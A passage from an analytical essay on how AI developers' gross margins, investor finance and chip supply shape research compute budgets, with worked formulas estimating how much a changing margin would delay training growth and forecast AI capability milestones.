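If payments are even within each period, $225 billion would cover them until early 2029, even without revenue from customers. Anthropic's non-computing costs, excluding the donation charge, took a third of revenue in the third quarter. If that share holds and the commitments are its whole computing bill, Anthropic needs revenue of about $105 billion to break even in the first year, and about $175 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue was $80 billion at the end of October, so revenue would have to slightly more than double and then stay there. That is modest for a company that grew by 47% in its slowest recent quarter. But Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, points out that the prospectus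 doesn't establish whether growth will continue at the rate needed to pay for the computing. Anthropic may also sign more contracts, which would raise the revenue it needs in both periods.

OpenAI depends much more on future fundraising. It has projected that from 2026 to 2030 it will spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in. Its forecasts for 2026 and 2027 total about $85 billion, so most of the outflow would come later, after it has used up much of the money it has now. The $278 billion is more than three times what Anthropic raised in its record share sale. At OpenAI's present size, a better margin would help only a little, so it also needs its revenue to grow. On revenue of $40 billion a year, the pace of its third quarter, ten more points of gross margin would add $4 billion a year in gross profit, or 7% of the average annual outflow.

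Google and Meta can pay for training from their large advertising profits, so they don't need gross profit from AI products. Their AI laboratories use the parent company's chips. Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five leading developers were using for research and serving combined at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range | Main outside finance |
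|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Investors |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's other businesses |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's other businesses |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX and its investors |

If gross profit from AI set the budget, the laboratories would rank differently by computing use. Anthropic's gross profit in 2025 was about a third of OpenAI's, but by December it used about two thirds as much computing. Meta, which sells little access to its models, was probably not far behind Anthropic. The estimates for Google and Meta have wide ranges because Epoch AI doesn't know how the parent companies divide their chips between these laboratories and their other work.

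Even a rich parent company can pay for only so much from its profits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI construction, so Google didn't intend to pay for all of it from current profits.

### Whether investors care about the margin

Anthropic's fundraising is the best argument that margins don't matter. In 2024 the company spent almost two dollars on serving for each dollar of sales, yet in March 2025 investors valued it at $61.5 billion. That September they invested another $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, although its margin for 2025 was only about 40%. A forecaster who assumed Anthropic could spend only its gross profit on training would have predicted almost no training in those years.

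But those investors were buying a share of later profits. PitchBook calculated that the $965 billion valuation of May 2026 required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 40% to 50%. Gross profit would be about $175 billion a year with a 50% margin on the lower revenue or a 40% margin on the higher. If investors came to expect a 20% margin on the higher revenue, they would expect about half that profit and would presumably pay much less for the shares.

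This would make outside finance more expensive without cutting it off. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling about 5% of the company. At half the valuation, it would have had to sell about 11% to raise the same amount. Existing shareholders might accept that for one year of training but would be less willing to accept it every year.

One analyst's estimate suggests that investors would tolerate considerable overspending. Rolfes, of PitchBook, values Anthropic at $1.42 trillion, and MarketWatch reports that this would fall to $1.27 trillion if the company's spending on computing passed $600 billion before 2031 and revenue didn't grow to match. At the lower valuation, selling 5% of the company would raise $64 billion instead of $71 billion. The scenario is plausible, since commitments due before 2031 are already $447.5 billion. But an 11% fall looks small for a company that had bought far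 more computing than it could use, and investors might react more strongly than the estimate implies.

Events in 2026 fit the view that margins matter. In July, SemiAnalysis reported doubts about whether AI labs could keep raising money, but expected Anthropic to use its better margins to invest in new models and extend its lead. OpenAI then tried to raise $30 billion in October and got $11 billion, while Anthropic sold its shares in November for more than it had asked. This is only one comparison, and margins may not fully explain it, because Anthropic also has more business customers, had grown faster over the year, and was offering shares that anyone could buy and resell.

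Suppliers have different motives from shareholders. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. A chip company that finances a customer's purchases makes sales it might otherwise lose, so it may keep providing money when an ordinary lender would stop. It still loses money if the customer never pays, and the customer can pay only out of gross profit or by raising money from others.

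The commitments also delay the effect of a change in margin. If Anthropic's margin fell in 2027, it would still have nearly as much computing that year because, like the company in Amodei's example, it orders computing in advance. Its managers would then order less for later years, and investors would offer less for its shares. The margin that affects training in a given year is therefore mostly the one managers and investors expected when the company signed its contracts.

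Expected gross profit probably limited the training budgets of 2025 and 2026, since nobody would lend or invest on this scale without it, but current gross profit clearly didn't set them. Anthropic's present cash might run out around 2028, when most of OpenAI's projected outflow will still be ahead, so forecasts beyond that point should not treat outside finance as independent of the gross margin.

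### When chips are scarcer than money

So far this has assumed that a developer with money can buy computing. In 2026 that has often been hard. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning in its prospectus that "the market for compute is intensely competitive", and that the cloud companies supplying it may put their own AI products first. If a developer can't get more chips, then

chips for research = all its chips − chips serving customers

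and the margin doesn't appear at all. Suppose a company has a million chips and uses 400,000 of them to serve customers. If demand rises by half, serving takes 600,000 and research drops from 600,000 to 400,000. This happens whether customers pay ten times the serving cost or barely cover it.

Something like this happened at OpenAI, though its total computing power was also growing, by about 4.5-fold during 2025 according to Epoch AI's estimate. Research's share of OpenAI's computing spending fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025. If chips were divided in the same proportions as spending, research computing still roughly tripled, but it would have grown about 4.5-fold if research had kept its share.

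The margin does affect what a company gives up by using a scarce chip for research, and whether it can afford another one. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour under a long contract and $4 at short notice. The table compares an hour of serving at OpenAI's 2025 margin for all users with an hour at Anthropic's 2026 margin.

| | 33% margin | 85% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from an hour of serving | $3.00 | $13.33 |
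| Gross profit at $2 an hour | $1.00 | $11.33 |
| Gross profit at $4 an hour | −$1.00 | $9.33 |

If customers are waiting, the company with the higher margin gives up $11.33 of gross profit for every hour it uses a chip for research, compared with $1 for the other company. A high margin is therefore a reason to move chips away from research when the company can't get more of them. Anthropic apparently did little of this, since it used nearly three quarters of its computing for research in the first half of 2026. Either its managers thought the research was worth several times what it cost, or fewer customers were waiting than the shortage suggests.

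The company with the higher margin can also afford to rent chips at $4 an hour and serve the extra customers without taking chips from research, while the other would lose $1 an hour. Anthropic did something similar in the third quarter, when it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing. Its computing expense rose by about 75% that quarter, although the number of chips must have risen by less because the price was higher. Rijo reports that Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud also rose, from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, in the week between its first two filings. During a shortage, chips are usually expensive and slow to arrive, and gross profit helps with the expense.

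The supply of AI chips is growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That is more computing power than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. These chips still need buildings and electricity before they can train anything, and several companies will share them. If supply catches up with demand, money will again be the main limit on research compute, and gross margins will matter more.

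### What research compute pays for

The best public breakdown of a leading developer's spending on computing is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. It draws on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving and $1 billion for research computing whose cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes research computing $2 billion. It then combined research with training, for a total of about $5 billion, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them. The documents dated from September, so part of this total was a projection.

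Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs. The most expensive was GPT-4.5's, which probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, it could have cost from $130 million to $1.2 billion. OpenAI's other releases from about the same period, including GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, were much cheaper. If every estimate is set at the top of its range, and the first section's rate of 4.5 × 10^17 operations per dollar is used for the models other than GPT-4.5, the final runs cost about $1.7 billion in total. That is a third of spending on research compute, and the true share was probably much smaller. The rest went to experiments and other development work.

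Later figures divide computing only between research and serving.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 74% | About half | 60% | 73% |
| Serving customers | 26% | About half | 40% | 27% |

OpenAI had to use a growing share of its chips to serve users, many of whom paid nothing. Anthropic needed a smaller share for serving, even as its sales rose sharply, because its revenue per chip grew so fast.

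Leading AI companies probably divide their research compute differently from companies that are catching up. Epoch AI argues that a company at the frontier has many plausible directions to pursue and must spend heavily on experiments to find out which ideas work. A company that is catching up can presumably skip some of those experiments because it already knows what worked for others. Dean forecast in 2025 that a leading company would use about 35% of its compute for experiments in 2027, 20% for generating training data and 20% for training runs. By that forecast, training runs would take only about a quarter of research compute.

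Another 5% to 10% in Dean's forecast goes to running AI systems that do research. OpenAI's median researcher already used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, according to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which the company published that November. That is $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. This counts as research compute because it is internal use.

The list price overstates OpenAI's cost. At the 70% compute margin it had in October 2025, $600,000 of use would cost it $180,000, so a thousand such researchers would cost $180 million. If research still accounts for about half of OpenAI's $50 billion in compute spending, that is less than 1% of the research budget. The total could be several times higher, because the median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users consume. The list price is also closer to the true cost when chips are scarce, since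 OpenAI could have sold the same tokens to a customer.

### From money to capability

A bigger research budget doesn't have to mean a bigger final training run. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had found better uses for the money in later stages of training and in experiments. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

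Anthropic described a similar pattern in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

At the first section's rate, 10^26 operations cost about $220 million. Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026. A forecaster who assumed that all of it went to a single training run would predict a run of 2.9 × 10^27 operations, at least 29 times what most of the year's models used. With the range of rents and chip utilisation that Denain and Wu consider plausible, the factor is between 12 and 55. A few models may have used more compute than the rest, but even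 a run of 10^27 operations would have used only about a third of the half-year's budget.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress. Money still matters, because researchers need compute to find out which algorithms work. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

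If Anthropic's research budget had been half as large, the company could still have paid for a final run of 10^26 operations about fifteen times over. But it would have had to run fewer experiments, and its researchers would later have found some algorithms more slowly or not at all.

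## How much the margin changes a takeoff forecast

A forecaster who treats all AI revenue as money for training will predict that training spending reaches each level too early. The size of the error depends on the margin, how fast revenue grows and how much of that growth comes from training. With the margins OpenAI and Anthropic have had, the error ranges from less than a month to almost four years. The calculations below illustrate this by applying the budget identity from the first section to round numbers. They don't come from a published takeoff model.

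### A constant margin

Suppose a company's revenue grows by a factor of g each year, its margin m never changes, all its gross profit goes to research compute, and it has no outside finance. If revenue is R today, it will be R × g^t after t years. The training budget will be m × R × g^t, but a forecaster who ignores serving costs will predict R × g^t. The real budget catches up with the prediction for today once growth has made up for the factor m, which happens when g^d = 1/m. Taking logarithms gives the delay, d:

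delay in years = ln(1/m) / ln(g)

If revenue is 100 and triples each year, a 43% margin gives a budget of 43 today and 129 in a year. The budget passes 100, the level of today's revenue, after about nine months. This delay is the same whether the budget is $100 million or $100 billion.

| Margin | Revenue grows 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 32.8 months | 12.1 months | 5.8 months |
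| 43% | 25.0 months | 9.2 months | 4.4 months |
| 85% | 4.8 months | 1.8 months | 0.8 months |

OpenAI's audited margin for 2025 was 43%, or 33% on the adjusted measure that counts free users, and its revenue has recently been tripling. Anthropic's reported margin is 85%, and its revenue grew twelvefold in a year. So the most realistic delays in the table are about nine months for OpenAI and under a month for Anthropic. If growth slows, the same margins will cause longer delays.

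Other costs add to the delay. If only a share *a* of gross profit goes to research compute, *a* × *m* replaces *m* in the formula. Anthropic's costs other than computing took about a third of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which left 52% of revenue for research compute. At tenfold growth, this raises the delay from 0.8 months to 3.4. At OpenAI, other costs used up the whole gross profit in 2025, so revenue alone wouldn't have paid for any training, and the formula can't be used to calculate a delay.

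The tenfold column can't describe the whole industry for long, because there aren't enough chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the three companies started with 25% of the total and increased their computing power tenfold in a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would have all of it.

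### A margin that rises or falls

When the margin changes, the budget grows at a different rate from revenue:

growth of the budget = growth of revenue × (new margin / old margin)

A rise in gross margin from 43% to 85% doubles the money each dollar of revenue leaves for training, and the reverse halves it. The table shows how fast the training budget grows while the margin is changing, if revenue triples every year.

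| Time the change takes | Margin rises from 43% to 85% | Margin falls from 85% to 43% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.9-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year |
| 2 years | 4.2-fold a year | 2.1-fold a year |
| 5 years | 3.4-fold a year | 2.6-fold a year |

Revenue growth can therefore understate the growth of the budget, as it recently did at Anthropic. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier. If its margin rose from 40% to 85% over the same period, its gross profit rose 29-fold.

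A gross margin of 85% has little room to rise, since even a margin of 100% would add only 18% to gross profit. It could fall much further, and other costs would make a fall more damaging. If those costs take a third of revenue, a fall in the margin from 85% to 43% cuts the money left for training from 52% of revenue to 10%. At threefold annual growth, this sets the training budget back by a year and a half, compared with seven months if there were no other costs.

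A constant margin affects a takeoff forecast like a lower starting point, while a falling margin acts like slower growth for as long as it keeps falling. Forecasts of AI ability show why the difference matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in the time it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) notes that long-range forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling time than to constant factors. In its example, a horizon of 39 minutes that doubles every 218 days reaches one month in about 4.8 years. Starting from half that horizon would add one doubling, or seven months. A doubling time 25% longer would add more than 14 months, and the delay would be longer still for more distant milestones.

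### When training pays for more training

So far revenue has grown at the same rate whatever the company spent on training. Now suppose that this year's training budget determines next year's revenue:

revenue next year = k × T^b

Here b measures how strongly sales respond to training. If b is 0.5, a company has to quadruple its training to double its revenue. If b is 1, doubling training doubles revenue. The constant k sets the scale. Because the budget is a × m × revenue, it follows that

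T next year = a × m × k × T^b

When b is below 1, each further increase in training adds proportionally less revenue, and the budget settles at a level where next year's T equals this year's. Setting them equal and dividing both sides by T^b gives T^(1−b) = a × m × k, so

long-run budget = (a × m × k)^(1/(1−b))

A margin of m therefore multiplies the long-run budget by m^(1/(1−b)). The example uses b = 0.5, k = 20 and a = 1, with a starting budget of 16.

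| Margin | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 64 | 128 | 181 | 256 |
| 40% | 16 | 32 | 45 | 54 | 64 |

Halving the margin cuts the long-run budget to a quarter. The company keeps half as much of each dollar of revenue, and its revenue also halves because its models are worse.

The budget stops growing in this example because only training can raise revenue. If k also rises every year, for instance because more businesses learn to use AI, the budget keeps growing at a rate that doesn't depend on the margin. The gap of m^(1/(1−b)) remains, and the delay formula becomes

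delay in years = ln(1/m) / ((1 − b) × ln(g))

where g is now the long-run growth of the budget. The next table compares the budget with what a forecaster would predict by treating all revenue as money for training, at threefold growth.

| Response of sales to training (b) | 43% margin: budget | Delay | 85% margin: budget | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% of prediction | 9 months | 85% of prediction | 2 months |
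| 0.5 | 18% | 18 months | 72% | 4 months |
| 0.8 | 1.5% | 46 months | 44% | 9 months |

These delays assume the feedback has had time to take effect, so a forecast for the next year or two would be off by less. But they are large enough that the margin matters in any forecast that models how revenue pays for training and training in turn raises revenue.

When b equals 1, the margin can determine whether the training budget grows or shrinks. The equation becomes T next year = a × m × k × T, so the budget grows only if a × m × k is greater than 1. Suppose each dollar of training brings in two dollars of revenue the next year (k = 2) and all gross profit goes back into training (a = 1). The budget then grows only if the margin is above 50%. At an 85% margin, a budget of 100 grows to 170 after one year and 289 after two. At 43%, it shrinks to 86 and then 74. If other costs take a third of revenue,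 the budget grows by only 3% a year even at an 85% margin.

Dario Amodei's view that customers pay roughly in proportion to the cost of training implies that b is 1. But some of the revenue growth probably came from customers who were slow to adopt AI, so b is more likely to be below 1.

### How outside finance changes the answer

Outside finance reduces the effect of the margin on research compute if investors don't react to the change in margin. In the first section, the company with no free users had gross profit of 60, other costs of 20 and outside finance of 50, which left 90 for research compute. If its margin halves, its gross profit falls by 30, and the effect on training depends on how much investors then provide.

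| | Outside finance | Research compute | Delay at threefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin stays at 60% | 50 | 90 | None |
| Margin halves and investors replace the lost profit | 80 | 90 | None |
| Margin halves and investors give the same amount | 50 | 60 | 4 months |
| Margin halves and investors give half as much | 25 | 35 | 10 months |

The margin doesn't matter in the second row, where investors replace every lost dollar. It also matters little when gross profit is small compared with the research budget, as at a young company. If gross profit is a tenth of the budget, halving the margin removes only 5% of it.

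Neither large developer is in that position. OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was about half of what it spent on research compute, so halving its margin would have cut research by about a quarter if investors had given the same amount. Anthropic has more to lose, because half of its gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 was about $7.2 billion, as much as it spent on research compute. But it can wait longer before cutting anything, because the $81 billion from its share sale could replace a quarterly loss of that size for almost three years.

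In the feedback model, the margin still matters when investors add a fixed amount, F, each year. With b = 1, the training budget follows T next year = a × m × k × T + F. If a × m × k is below 1, the budget settles at F / (1 − a × m × k). Using k = 2 and a = 1 again, $10 billion a year from investors supports a training budget of $71 billion at a 43% margin but only $25 billion at 30%. At the higher margin, more of the investors' money comes back as gross profit, which pays for more training.

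### From slower spending to slower progress

A delay in spending needn't cause an equal delay in what AI can do. The most direct published study of slower compute growth is by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve only as fast as the compute for experiments allows. Between 2019 and 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates. In the model, this implies that the two growth rates are proportional:

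future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If compute growth falls by half, so does the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues also considered researchers' labour as a second input. In that case, if compute growth halved while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

The paper tests one part of the theory on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family vary in size but were trained with nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. The expected straight-line relationship between the logarithms of compute and time horizon explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The paper estimates that ten times as much training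 compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 if algorithms stay the same. Two families are not decisive evidence, according to the paper, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute grows at nearly its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. A time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the same milestone arrives seven years late. Allowing for the flattening increases the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

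The dates are less useful than the sizes of the delays, because Whitfill and colleagues started from a doubling time of seven months, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites more recent METR estimates of four to seven months. A fall in the margin would also cause less delay than the slowdown Whitfill and colleagues studied, because the margin would eventually stop falling. If it fell from 85% to 43% over two years while revenue tripled annually, the budget's exponential growth rate would be 31% lower. By their rule, time horizons would also grow 31% more slowly for those two years and end up seven months behind. They would then return to their old growth rate, whereas the delays from a permanent slowdown keep getting longer.

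Other models give research compute less weight. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI development, uses a calibration in which quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. In its model, compute doubles every six months, and AI takes 18 months to go from doing all of a developer's coding to outperforming the top human experts. With half as much research compute throughout that period, the same equations would give about 22 months. The delay is shorter than the six months compute takes to double because progress in the model also speeds up as AI gets better at research.

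*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, halving compute would slow progress by 27%. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have bought more research compute to keep its faster researchers busy, and that counting this reduces AI's share to less than half. If he is right, the money for that compute contributed more to the acceleration than METR's estimate implies.

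The margin is still unlikely to be the largest uncertainty in a forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and gradually more slowly after that. Two of the model's eight parameters moved the date most: how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and how much better AI has to become to automate more of the research. The relative importance of labour and compute had a modest effect, because both were growing quickly. But METR didn't test slower growth in compute, so its result doesn't show how much a lower margin would matter.

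*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes deliberately slowing AI by limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. The company in their example uses 64% of its compute for this research, so the cap would cut research compute by more than three quarters. The simple delay formula gives 16 months for a cut of that size at threefold annual growth. By either estimate, halving the research budget would delay an intelligence explosion by months rather than years, provided the smaller budget kept growing.

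A pause in training alone has much less effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to the main stage of training its next model will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, whereas a lower margin could reduce the money for experiments as well as for training runs.

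### Contracts, construction and cheap software progress

The formulas assume that a company adjusts its compute smoothly as money comes in. Because developers order compute years ahead, a fall in the margin reduces their compute later and more abruptly than the formulas predict.

The feedback model also assumes that training brings in revenue after one year, but the wait may be getting longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, renting a few chips takes almost no time, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors who want to see returns before they pay for the next expansion therefore have to wait longer. On past trends, a developer would have a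 trillion-dollar stock of computing around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. In the example with b = 1, a company with an 85% margin multiplied its budget by 1.7 in each round. If a round takes two years instead of one, the budget grows by 30% a year instead of 70% at the same margin.

Data centre lead times can shrink. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI notes that automation might speed up construction. Even so, for a few years, construction time could affect how much compute a company has more than a change of several percentage points in its margin would.

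Software progress could make the formulas too pessimistic. Whitfill and colleagues assume there is no "software-only" explosion, in which AI keeps accelerating its own development without more compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines that possibility, holding the number of chips and human researchers constant. AI has to improve fast enough both in the share of research tasks it can do and in how much research it does per chip. Progress keeps accelerating if the returns are above 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles the relevant quantity. The central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for research per chip, and progress takes off in 49% of simulations. It takes off in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

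If that happened, a company could make rapid progress on a budget that had stopped growing, and a delay calculated from spending would be too long. But the model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments and training, and a lower margin could limit both of those. In the AI Futures Project's model, most progress towards AGI usually comes from software, but better coding helps less as developers run short of compute for experiments.

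Some algorithms are also useful only to a company that can afford large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in one of 10^25. A company that couldn't afford the larger run would miss most of that gain. Davidson thinks this is only a small obstacle to a software-only explosion, given how AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress, but he wants them to publish the data needed to check.
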